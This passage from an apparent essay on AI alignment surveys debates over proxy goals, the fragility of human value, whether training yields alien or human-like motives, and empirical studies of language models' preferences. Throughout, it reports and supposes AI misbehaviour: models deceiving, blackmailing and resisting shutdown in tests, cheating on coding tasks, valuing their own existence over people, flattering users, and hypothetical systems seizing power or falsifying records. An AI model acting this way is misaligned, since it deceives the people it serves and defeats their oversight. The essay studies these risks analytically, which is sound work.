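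On the third definition, life is information that can copy itself. The system reads the DNA of every villager, cow and weed, engraves the sequences on quartz plates and buries copies on three continents. When the river rises, the system sends the boats to the archive rather than to the villagers. The villagers wanted to go on living their lives, and preserving their genes doesn't let them do that.

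If the engineers explain that they meant human life, the system bans ladders and river swimming, and it keeps a dying man of ninety-four on a ventilator for months while he begs it to stop. If they add that it needs people's consent, it becomes extremely good at getting people to agree. Each correction is sensible, but the engineers think of it only after something has gone wrong. They can keep correcting a weak system this way because its mistakes are small, but they may not get a second chance with a system that controls the river and the hospital.

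### When a measure becomes a target

Engineers who can't write down a whole value usually give the system a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the example of a university department that measures its research success by its number of publications. At first the number is informative, because people who do good research tend to publish it. Once the department tries to maximise the number, its members send journals many variations of the same paper.

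In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky objects in his essay *Magical Categories* that a powerful machine might satisfy such a recogniser by covering the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding a step towards the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a model in which even a small reward for an instrumental goal can keep an agent from ever moving on to the final one. Suppose a system earns one point for each day it treats patients in an epidemic. Ending the epidemic earns 100 points, but then there are no patients for a year. That averages about 0.27 points a day, so a system that maximizes its average score will keep the epidemic going.

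### What happens to the goods a goal leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out conditions under which an incomplete goal is certain to do harm. Their model assumes the following:

- People care about several goods, and more of any of them is better.
- Resources are limited, and every good uses some of them up.
- The machine's goal mentions only some of the goods.
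- The machine pushes its goal as high as it will go, and nobody changes the goal.

They first prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every good its goal leaves out will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could give up a little of an omitted good, use the resources for something its goal includes, and score higher.

That need not be a disaster, so their main theorem adds two conditions. A large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted good must be able to fall far enough. If both hold, the true value eventually drops below any given level.

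A small example follows the same pattern. A village has 30 units of resources to divide between food, health and company. The true value of a division is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. Company is hard to measure, so the machine's goal counts only food and health:

true value = ln(food) + ln(health) + ln(company)

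proxy = ln(food) + ln(health)

| Food | Health | Company | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 3.22 | 6.21 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| 12.5 | 12.5 | 5 | 5.05 | 6.66 |
| 14.5 | 14.5 | 1 | 5.35 | 5.35 |
| 14.995 | 14.995 | 0.01 | 5.42 | 0.81 |

If the village starts with plenty of company and too little food, the machine makes things better at first. The true value peaks when the village has 10 units of each good. After that, the true value falls from 6.91 to 0.81, but an official who watched only the proxy would still see progress, because the proxy rises from 4.61 to 5.42. At 0.001 units of company, the true value would be −1.49.

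Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a simulated system that recommends online content. Its designers cared about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, but could include only two of these in the system's goal. Whichever two they chose, the overall result eventually became worse than it had been at the start.

### When the result does not apply

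Suppose the law guarantees the villagers at least 5 units of company. The machine then has to stop when the true value is 6.66, still above the 6.21 they started with. As Neth points out, the theorem shows only that optimising the proxy would be very bad if an omitted good could fall low enough.

The way the goods combine also matters. If the true value were the sum of the three amounts, it would be 30 however the machine divided them. In real life, some goods also support each other, whereas in the model each good only uses up resources. If lonely farmers grew less food, for example, a machine whose goal was food would have a reason to protect company.

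Neth's other criticism is that the theorem excludes any measure of value with a worst possible level, although proxies can do harm under such measures too. He suggests a simpler condition, which is that some good left out of the machine's goal is above its minimum today, and losing it completely would leave people worse off than now, whatever else they gained. Many people would say this about freedom or friendship. If they are right, the machine will make things worse than they are today, provided it runs long enough to settle. Neth does not estimate how long that would take.

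Reviewers of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) also questioned how far its results apply to current real-world settings, according to NeurIPS's summary of the reviews.

There are also some possible solutions within the model. The machine could leave everything its goal doesn't mention as it is, or people could revise the goal at regular intervals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two can reach the best possible state. Neth replies that this requires people to measure the goods they left out of the goal because they couldn't measure them. He considers a more modest rule, under which people stop the machine whenever things seem to be getting worse and try a better proxy. This works only if people notice in time and the machine is corrigible, meaning that it lets them stop it.

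*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) explains why power makes such mistakes worse. A humanoid robot with random settings in its control program will probably fall over and lie there, but a superintelligent robot that pursues a random goal will rearrange the world to suit that goal. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. This is true whether they write the goal in code, learn it from people's choices or derive it from a written constitution.

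Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount makes it both safe and useful. Their result covers only goals about outcomes. A system that imitates people has a different kind of goal, but it would be less useful for curing a disease that nobody knows how to cure.

### Whether value is fragile

Human values are complex, in the sense that a full description of them would be long. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that leaving out a single part could make the future nearly worthless. He imagines a future that preserves all our values except our dislike of boredom. Its inhabitants might relive one perfect experience forever.

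A reader commenting on *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, the longer version of Yudkowsky's 2011 paper, objects that any efficient system will act as if it were bored, because it has to keep looking for better options. But such a system would look only in order to find the best option, and it could stop once it was sure it had found it. People, however, want new songs even when they already know very good ones.

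Carlsmith reconstructs the general argument for fragility like this:

1. A slightly wrong set of values agrees well with the right one in familiar cases.
2. A very powerful system searches a far larger range of possible futures.
3. Most of that range is unfamiliar, and there the agreement breaks down.
4. So the future that scores highest on the slightly wrong values is, by the right ones, no better than one picked at random.
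5. A future picked at random would contain almost nothing of value.

Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down in step 3. He also cites Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are special because they remove a whole value, as in a world without boredom or consciousness. A world whose inhabitants need slightly less variety than we do might be a very good one. In the village example, leaving out company altogether is a disaster, but a machine that undervalued it by only a tenth would divide the resources almost as well as the villagers would.

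The economist Robin Hanson thinks the argument proves too much. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, his 2025 review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he summarises them as arguing that we can learn little from training about what an AI system will want once it is far more powerful, that most of the things it could want would lead it to kill us, and that the future it made would contain little happiness. Hanson replies that our descendants will also change in ways we can't predict, through culture and natural selection, so the same reasoning implies that they will be joyless and will kill anyone weaker than themselves. He rejects that conclusion. He suspects that joy is common among minds, that we can learn something from training about later wants, and that people may have a long time to respond to how AI systems behave.

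A comment under his review points out that most ways of joining pieces of iron don't make an engine, and random changes to an engine's design will soon ruin it, but a good engineer can change the design and keep the engine working. On this view, value can survive change if those who make the changes care about preserving it. That answers only part of the objection, because nobody designs most cultural change either. A villager from 1700 might be appalled that her descendants rarely pray, but she would understand why they were crying at a funeral. Those descendants had human bodies and were raised by people who already held human values. That makes them different from an AI system, but it also means that inherited values can change a good deal without everything being lost. Hanson's objection therefore counts against the claim that any change destroys value. A system that starts with values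 further from ours and changes without anyone's guidance could still end up with values much further away.

Carlsmith asks whether the fragility of value would also set people against each other. Some of his friends would be happy to repeat a perfect experience for ever, or to spend their lives in an experience machine. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky suggests, these friends would be as dangerous to him as a paperclip maximiser, at least if they gained the power to remake the universe. Classical utilitarians, who want the most happiness, and negative utilitarians, who want the least suffering, agree about many ordinary cases. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might end all life to prevent suffering.

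One answer is that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He thinks that many people would make a much better future than a paperclip maximiser would, and that claims that human values are fragile may go too far in the human case. But he points out that people have never had to find out what their neighbours would do with absolute power. They get along partly because laws and rivals limit what anyone can do. People demand that a machine's values match ours exactly largely because they imagine a machine that nothing limits.

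### Understanding a value and holding it

A system understands a value if it can tell which things are better by that value, including in new cases. It holds the value if its own choices depend on that value. A con man who befriends a lonely widow may understand her loneliness better than her son does, and he uses that understanding to empty her bank account. Finding out who cares about her would require seeing what each of them does when helping her costs money and nobody is watching.

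Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, started a dispute about this in 2023. His argument was roughly as follows.

1. Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had expected it to be very hard to produce a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones as well as people do.
2. Anyone can describe an outcome to GPT-4 and ask whether it is good, and its answers are about as sensible as an ordinary person's.
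3. Developers can use answers like these to judge what another system plans to do.

Conclusion: an important part of the problem has turned out to be easier than expected.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, but worried that it wouldn't be motivated by them. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. A system that is wrong about bacteria will make wrong predictions about them. But a system that wants algae instead of villages can predict everything perfectly, so improving its science doesn't push it towards better goals.

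Barnett had anticipated part of this reply. He argued that developers now have a usable way to judge outcomes before they have a superintelligence. He wasn't claiming that anyone had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. His point weakens some of the old examples. A current language model would not confuse a galaxy of tiny smiling faces with happy people, and the engineers could use it to learn in advance what was wrong with locking the pharmacy.

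The judge is still a proxy, and a powerful system might find outcomes that the judge wrongly approves of. Neth cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2023) that trained systems against a simplified model of what people wanted. The systems' real performance first improved and then got worse, much like the true value in the village. A better judge would delay that fall, but nobody knows whether the delay would be long enough for a superintelligence.

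Critics also argue that bad goals can be corrected. Developers do this in training whenever they mark down an answer, and they can correct finer mistakes as a system improves. A system that has learned not to lie can then learn that it may keep a surprise party secret. This is a fair point about present methods, but developers can correct only what they can see and judge. They would give the same marks to a system that behaved well just to please them as to one that cared.

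### What the remedies leave unsolved

A system could learn people's values from what they do instead of from a written list. Someone who forgets to mention company in a survey about their values may still spend every Saturday evening with friends. But behaviour also reflects mistakes, such as believing that an open bakery is locked, and weaknesses. If a man smokes but says he wants to quit, the system has to decide whether he values the cigarette or his health. It also can't observe what people would do in situations that have never arisen.

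Developers often use people's ratings of answers instead, which introduces other distortions. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that people reward agreement more reliably than correction, and that raters without expert knowledge mistake fluency, confidence and length for quality. They want developers to train AI on what people aspire to when they think about the AI they would like to have. Under their proposal, the system's objective is competence, meaning it really solves the user's problem, but it must also be accurate, honest and lawful. If it can't meet all these conditions, it refuses.

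Kazeev and Phan treat honesty as a limit that good results can't override, because a system that pursued only good results would learn to lie when lying helped. It might exaggerate a treatment's chances of success so that patients kept taking it. Their scheme would prevent a good deal of flattery and fraud, but it takes the user's goal as given. A competent, honest and law-abiding system could still follow the instruction to protect life while using the wrong definition of life.

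In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a goal for an AI system called coherent extrapolated volition. The system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and would act where those wishes agreed. This could correct many errors that learning from behaviour would copy. But someone has to decide whose wishes count and how to improve them, and different methods might give different answers. The wishes might also conflict, as Carlsmith's utilitarians suggest. And the system must already have the goal of carrying out the result. *Value is complex and fragile* quotes Yudkowsky's view that you could safely say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for" only to an AI that shared all your standards of judgement.

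Companies already use written constitutions to address this problem. Anthropic published a long constitution for Claude in January 2026. It gives reasons for most of its guidance and relies more on the model's judgement than on fixed rules, although it includes a few absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's rules above instructions from businesses that use its models, and ranks those above instructions from individual users. Publishing these documents lets outsiders criticise a developer's choices, and a model that understands ordinary language can apply them to cases their writers never considered.

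A constitution still depends on words like "harm" and "dignity", so it works only if the model applies them to new cases roughly as people would. It also has to shape the model's goals. If another AI system grades the model's answers on how well they fit the text, those grades are one more proxy, and the model might learn to write answers that get good grades without having the values the text describes.

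## Whether training produces human-like or alien motives

Even if a developer wrote down what people care about, a system could learn from that description and still acquire different motives, because training rewards behaviour and different motives can produce the same behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think this would almost certainly happen to a superintelligence built by anything like present methods. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call the preferences of a mature AI system "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". They argue mainly by comparison with evolution.

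### What natural selection produced

A squirrel that hides nuts probably doesn't know that winter is coming. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an essay on the book's website, explains that squirrels with an urge to hide nuts survived more winters, whether or not they understood why. A squirrel that wanted descendants and planned for them might do better, since the few existing studies suggest that squirrels lose over 70 per cent of the nuts they hide. But planning requires a brain that understands winter, food and mating, and evolution could produce an urge much more easily. Beavers similarly plug holes when they hear running water, but ignore a visible leak that researchers have silenced.

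Our ancestors had to eat before they understood nutrition, and they evolved a liking for sweet things, which usually contained calories. People now enjoy sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories, and have sex with contraception. *IABIED Book Review*, an online review, retells the book's story of two aliens who try to predict what humans will want. One expects them to care only about leaving descendants, because natural selection favoured that. The other correctly expects a mixture of drives that used to lead to descendants. When people learned what natural selection had favoured, they didn't make it their goal.

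The argument from evolution to AI goes roughly like this.

1. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, and produced creatures that want sweetness, sex and friendship.
2. Those wants led to descendants in the conditions where they evolved, but less reliably once people had new options.
3. Training favours whatever earns a high score, and tends to use the mechanism that is easiest to produce.
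4. So an AI system's drives may match its developers' wishes only in conditions like those of training.
5. A superintelligence would have many options that never came up in training.

Conclusion: it would probably pursue things that its developers neither wanted nor predicted.

The review adds an experiment that it says the book doesn't mention. In 2022, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level in a video game called CoinRun. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still ran to the end and rarely got the coin. Going to the coin and going to the end had earned the same rewards, so nothing in training favoured the right goal. Researchers call this mismatch between the rewarded goal and the learned one "inner misalignment".

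More varied training can help, such as moving the coin around from the start. But developers have to know what to vary, and they can't safely test a system by giving it real chances to seize a country. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* finds the same ambiguity in chatbots. A model that helps people can receive the same ratings as one that gets people to say it helped, but the second has an incentive to flatter them.

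### Carlsmith's doubts about alien drives

In November 2025 Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, reconstructed the book's argument in three premises.

1. AI systems built by anything like current techniques will have a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce high-scoring behaviour in training.
2. What such systems want most is a world that people would find almost worthless.
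3. A superintelligence with such drives could take over the world and get what it wants most.

Conclusion: a superintelligence built this way would create an almost worthless world.

The second premise relies on the fragility of value. Carlsmith doubts the first partly because a language model learns concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from human text before developers start to shape its conduct. By contrast, evolution couldn't make people want inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, an organism's success in spreading its genes, including through its relatives) directly, because nobody had that concept until recently. Quintin Pope had made a similar point in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. A model can understand honesty without being motivated by it, but Carlsmith thinks that having the concept so early makes honesty more likely to become one of its motives.

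On the book's website, *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier...* answers this objection with "Yes, but this doesn't help much." It compares the task to getting monkeys at typewriters to produce Shakespeare. If someone corrects their typos and asks for only the first act of *Hamlet*, the odds improve enormously but remain hopeless. This comparison assumes that the odds were tiny to begin with, which is the point in dispute. Developers who reward honest answers are selecting for honesty, not relying on chance to produce it. The page's better point is that a drive could be related to a human concept without being the one we want, such as a drive to be thanked instead of a drive to be kind.

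Carlsmith also points out that fairly simple training has produced good behaviour in some situations unlike those in training. He thinks many people who worry about AI learn only from the failures. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, told a reporter that he was the only person it had ever loved. Anyone who took this as evidence that good motives are hard to instil should also count the rarity of such behaviour in later chatbots as evidence that it is easier. That is correct, but the later evidence may be weak, because developers train hard for a pleasant manner and a model with strange motives would probably have one too.

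In tests, models have deceived people and resisted shutdown. Carlsmith observes that they mostly did so for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing a task, avoiding harm, or perhaps surviving. When he wrote, he had seen no especially worrying case of a model going rogue for a strange goal, though he warned that this could change fast.

He concedes a good deal to Yudkowsky and Soares. He thinks that if we really understood how current models make decisions, we might well find their motives very strange, and that more powerful models might be at least as strange. In a talk in December 2025, Joe Carlsmith read from a model's written reasoning about whether to cheat on a task. The text kept repeating the phrase "they parted illusions" and included worries that "watchers" might catch the model. He said it was unclear what to make of this, but that it could suggest an alien mind that might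 betray people.

Even so, he argues, strange motives needn't be catastrophic. An image classifier can mistake a doctored picture of a gorilla for a school bus, which no person would do, and still be reliable enough to use. To conclude that strange motives will lead to disaster, one must also show that the system will be strange in the situations that matter, and in a way that leads it to seize power.

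### A dispute about evidence

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), of the AI company Mechanize, argue that the book has almost no evidence for its main claim. They complain that it relies on parables and that its theory seems to fit whatever AI systems do. The closest thing to evidence they found is a list on the book's website, in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*. The list includes models that schemed and blackmailed in tests, a model that cheated on coding tasks, chatbots that fed people's delusions, and xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all this behaviour is distinctly human.

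The website also warns that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its motives, because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could equally suspect a coworker who brings in homemade cookies of being a poisoner, but nobody would without specific evidence. This is a good answer to anyone who treats friendliness as a sign of a plot. But we trust the coworker partly because we know from long experience that very few people poison their colleagues, and we have no such experience with superintelligences.

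Barnett and colleagues' objection to the comparison with evolution is more technical. Natural selection can change only genes, which contain nothing an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the method used to train AI networks, adjusts all of a network's internal numbers directly, so they compare it to the way a person's brain learns. A child who grows up where everyone thinks lending money at interest is wrong will very probably think so too.

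Training allows much finer control than natural selection, but that control doesn't help if the training examples fit two goals equally well. For example, developers used this kind of training on the CoinRun agent, and it still learned the wrong goal.

Barnett and colleagues also deny that people will get only one chance to make a superintelligence safe. They expect AI systems to pass through a stage at which, like Microsoft, they are hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. Developers could still find and correct faults during that stage. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such systems to young dragons, which might behave well until they were big enough to burn their owners. Gradual progress would help most if faults appeared early and systems had no reason to hide them.

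*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line reply by S.K., gives an example of behaviour that seems less human. OpenAI's model GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it on Reddit. S.K. also points out that no current model could survive without people or take over the world, so the fact that none has tried is little evidence of what a more capable one would do. Human motives would not be much comfort either, since many ordinary Germans supported the Nazis. A reader of the Mechanize essay similarly called the argument about alien preferences a red herring, because a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences could also cause a disaster.

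Another reader objected that a logical argument about future systems can be good evidence before any examples exist, which is true if the argument is valid and its premises are well supported. But the first premise in Carlsmith's reconstruction is a claim about what training does, so experiments can provide evidence for or against it. Yudkowsky and Soares say to look for evidence in strange and high-pressure situations. For this to be a fair test, they would also have to count good behaviour in those situations as evidence against their theory.

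### Characters learned from text

Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a different account of training in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, because it has to predict what all sorts of people and fictional characters will say next. Later training selects and refines one of these personas, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. In their view, the Assistant's traits largely explain how an AI assistant behaves.

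On this view, each training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. In symbols:

P(character | answer) ∝ P(answer | character) × P(character)

Suppose there are only two possible characters, an honest programmer with a probability of 99 per cent and a saboteur with a probability of 1 per cent. The honest programmer leaves a security hole in one program in a thousand, and the saboteur in one in two. After a single example with a security hole, the probability of the saboteur rises from 1 to about 83 per cent. But if the user asked for an insecure program and both characters would have written one, the probability stays at 1 per cent.

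The numbers are invented, but experiments have found the same pattern. Researchers trained models to write insecure code without being asked, and the models began saying they wanted to harm people or take over the world. When the prompts requested insecure code, the same training did not have this broad effect. In GPT-4o, a pattern of internal activity that strongly controlled this behaviour also appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Marks and colleagues think a strict version of the formula is too strong, because later training also teaches models some new things.

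The model's main prediction is that harmful behaviour will come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, rather than from drives nobody could have imagined. In one test, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants and wrote the start of its reasoning themselves, with words about hiding a secret goal. Claude completed the thought with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded an interest in paperclips. Claude had probably picked up the idea from stories about dangerous AI.

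AI assistants also do things that people don't. They have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and odd strings of text can get them to answer requests they would normally refuse. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is playing a human-like character badly, like a novelist who has a clever character give a wrong answer because the novelist doesn't know the right one. This is plausible for arithmetic mistakes. But if researchers explained every strange action this way, the persona selection model would be as hard to refute as Barnett and colleagues say the alien-drives theory is.

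### The actress and the character

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a model shouldn't be treated as human just because it imitates humans. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, another page on the book's website, describes an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say. She doesn't get drunk herself, and her predictions would get worse if she did. Likewise, a network doesn't need to become angry to predict angry people.

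Marks and colleagues could accept this, because they distinguish the network from the characters it simulates. The key question for safety is whether the network has goals of its own. On one view, it is like an alien creature, often called a shoggoth, that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. On the opposite view, it is like an operating system that runs the simulation, and any goals belong to the characters. An intermediate possibility is that a simple mechanism switches between characters, perhaps in whatever way keeps users talking, even if none of the characters cares about that.

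One experiment gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a person promised to flip a coin. On heads, the assistant would solve a probability problem, and on tails, it would help poison a city's water. The model had to continue the person's message rather than write the assistant's reply. It gave "heads" 88 per cent and "tails" 1 per cent. Before the later stage of training, the model typically gave about even odds across many versions of the test. That stage had therefore affected more than the assistant's replies. Either the network had acquired preferences, or the assistant's traits had carried over into other text.

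Marks and colleagues don't know how complete their account is. Systems that learn chess from scratch by reinforcement learning pursue goals without simulating a character, so more reinforcement learning could give language models goals that belong to no character. Developers greatly increased this kind of training during 2025, but Marks and colleagues didn't find that the persona selection model became less useful for predicting behaviour. They think it might become less useful if systems learned to run factories or interpret industrial sensors, where human characters offer less guidance. *A new paper and microsite about self-models and identity in AIs* raises another doubt about whether a human-like identity would remain stable once AI systems have more room to reflect on what they are.

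### Observations that would separate the views

Both accounts can explain an assistant that is usually pleasant and one that blackmails someone to avoid being replaced, as people and fictional machines sometimes do. The accounts differ on the cases below.

| Observation | If training produces alien drives | If training selects human-like characters |
|---|---|---|
| Training in one vice brings out other vices that people associate with it | No particular reason to expect it | Expected |
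| Stories about decent AI systems improve a model's conduct in unrelated situations | The improvement should fail in extreme conditions | Expected, and it should last if the character does |
| A model takes serious risks for a goal that no human text contains | Expected at some point | Strong evidence against it |
| Models become less human-like as they learn more from sources other than text | Expected | A sign that characters explain less than they used to |

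Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, in which adding more descriptions of well-behaved AI to the early training text made the resulting assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of badly behaved AI made it behave worse. The study doesn't show what such an assistant would do if it had enough power to ignore its developers.

The most informative observation would be a goal that no human text contains, but it would be hard to recognise. Making paperclips wouldn't qualify, because people have written about that goal for years. Suppose a system in charge of a village's reservoirs kept falsifying its records so that it could produce a particular pattern of ripples, which nobody had described or rewarded. If the pattern served no other purpose and the system kept producing it even though this seriously interfered with its official task, that would be good evidence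 of an alien drive. Researchers would have to rule out a simple malfunction, and they couldn't rely on the system's own explanation, since it could easily explain its behaviour in terms of human motives.

If the persona selection model is right, developers have a better chance of teaching good values than Yudkowsky and Soares think, because they can draw on the many decent characters in human writing. Developers could also teach a bad character by accident. Suppose a hospital rewards its AI system for making waiting times look shorter than they are. The managers may want only better figures, but the system could learn to be a character who deceives patients, and later lie to one about her test results.

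## What tests show about the values of present models

If a hospital accidentally trained its AI system to deceive patients, its managers might not find out by talking to the system. They would learn more by testing what it chooses. Researchers test language models by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes, comparing their judgements with people's, and putting them in situations where acting decently makes a target harder to reach.

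### Whether a model's choices fit together

A model has values in a useful sense only if its choices are fairly consistent. Suppose it prefers a new clinic to a new road and a new road to a new school, but also prefers the school to the clinic. Nobody could use those answers to predict how it would spend a village's budget.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. A model saw two outcomes at a time and had to answer with the letter of the one it preferred. It saw them in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. The researchers then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model seemed to favour it. Each utility has an average, *μ*, and a spread, *σ*, which allows for inconsistent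 answers. For outcomes *x* and *y*:

P(model chooses *x*) = Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²))

Φ is a standard function that turns any number into a probability. It gives one half for 0 and approaches 1 as the number rises. If the parrot had an average of 2 and the other option had an average of 1, both with a spread of 1, the model would choose the parrot about 76 per cent of the time.

This formula fitted the choices of larger models better. Larger models also produced fewer cycles like the one with the clinic, the road and the school. In the largest, fewer than 1 in 100 randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. If a model chose at random between the two outcomes in each pair, about a quarter of the sets would form cycles.

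Mazeika and colleagues report some disturbing preferences, including models that valued their own existence above the well-being of people. If such a preference guided a powerful system, human flourishing would depend on the system's own interests. But the models were choosing between sentences, and they could neither bring about the outcomes described nor explain their choices. The researchers also retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly. This reduced its political bias, even in new scenarios, so developers can change at least some of these preferences.

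Newer models also make fairly consistent choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested seven of them on choices between outcomes concerning religion, animals, countries and policy. For each model and subject, the researchers used some of the choices to build a single ranking of the outcomes. These rankings correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the remaining choices.

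Philosophers often object that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices, and that the real test is whether it predicts new ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) therefore took outcomes from "Utility Engineering" and made each the middle rung of a ladder of seven versions, from worst to best. One ladder might run from a dirty river with a few surviving fish to a clean one full of native species. The researchers had models choose between every rung and the same 30 outcomes from outside the ladder. A model that chooses the dirty river over a new library should also choose the clean river over the library.

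With 100 ladders and 30 outside outcomes, each model produced 3,000 series of seven results. A series passed if the model never became less likely to choose the ladder's outcome as that outcome improved. Across 16 versions of the models, an average of 59.5 per cent passed. When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time, but this preference didn't reliably carry over to their choices between a rung and an outside outcome.

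Larger models weren't consistently better. Without reasoning, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed 25.3 per cent of the series, the middle one 54.1 per cent and the largest 41.3 per cent. Reasoning raised these figures to 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6 per cent.

This test is strict, because a series fails if it dips even slightly, and most series did broadly rise. It can also be too generous, because a model that chooses the river over the library whatever state the river is in produces a flat line and passes. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.1 per cent, but its results were notably flat, and it had also written the ladders. The two studies are compatible if models have a rough order of preference that often fails in the details. Such an order is enough to predict some of their choices, but not enough to trust them with decisions that depend on fine comparisons.

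Consistency also varied by subject. With reasoning on, the models passed 89 per cent of the series about life and species, but only 39 per cent of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the training text contains more disagreement about freedom and religion than about protecting species. The high score for life is only mildly reassuring, because the test checks whether a model prefers more of a good thing, not how it would weigh that good against a village. The low score for freedom is worrying for people like the baker with bad knees, because an agent with firm views about her health and uncertain ones about her freedom might interfere with her choices.

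### How close the judgements are to people's

A perfectly consistent model could still have terrible values, so researchers also compare models with people. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected 40 million decisions from people around the world about whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't avoid a crash. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave similar dilemmas to 75 versions of language models. He varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age and social status, and whether the potential victims were humans or pets.

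For each factor, he measured how much it changed a model's choices. This gave nine numbers for each model, which he compared with the nine for people overall. The distance between the two sets, *D*, tended to fall as the number of adjustable values inside the model, *S*, rose:

*D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10)

A tenfold increase in model size reduces the distance from people by about 21 per cent (a factor of 10^(−0.10)), so halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times as large. Size accounted for only half of the variation between models, and the sizes of commercial models were estimates. Models that reasoned before answering were also closer to people, especially when they were small.

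This improvement may be evidence that more capable systems will share our judgements, but it is slow, and Takemoto doubts that size alone is an efficient route to human-like judgement. The models are also scored against an average of what people chose, which isn't always what they ought to choose. If people favour high-status pedestrians over low-status ones, a model scores better for doing the same.

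Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, asked about values in general and got a less encouraging result. They compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who took part in the World Values Survey, scoring each person and model on ten values, including security, tradition, achievement and power. Most of the leading models fell outside the range of the human groups. The human type nearest to the models liked novelty, power and independence, and included only about one person in ten.

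In one comparison, the leading commercial models were on average 87 per cent further from the human average than a typical person was. Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly three times as far from it as a typical person, but Claude Opus 4.6 was only 15 per cent further. Successive generations of the GPT, Qwen and Llama models gave more tightly clustered answers. Additional training to follow instructions moved some models towards the human average and others away from it, so such training doesn't guarantee values closer to ours.

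Zhang and colleagues also describe the models' values as less varied than people's. The comparison is partly unfair because it sets one model's repeated answers against those of a whole nation. One person who answered the same questions thousands of times would also vary less than her country. In their table, the smaller open models also gave less varied answers on average than the leading commercial ones, which doesn't fully fit the claim that values become less varied as models advance.

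The two studies can both be right, since a model could judge car crashes much as people do and still describe unusual priorities in a survey. But both measure models only on factors and values that people already recognise, which limits what they can show about the first premise of the argument for danger. A system that cared about predictability, like the one that refused to sell the train ticket, might get a high score for security, and nothing in its results would show that it had a different concept of good.

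In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) studied what models chose to do when nobody gave them a goal. In their game, players chose which of six potions to brew and tried to discover the recipe. The 175 human players explored gradually and differed widely from one another. Most of the models either found one recipe and kept using it or learned surprisingly little, and repeated runs of the same model were similar. Asking two of the models to act like the students in the original study helped only a little. Brewing the same potion 100 times is harmless, but a system that set goals for a whole district in this way might neglect much of what makes residents' lives interesting.

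### Good deeds and good grammar

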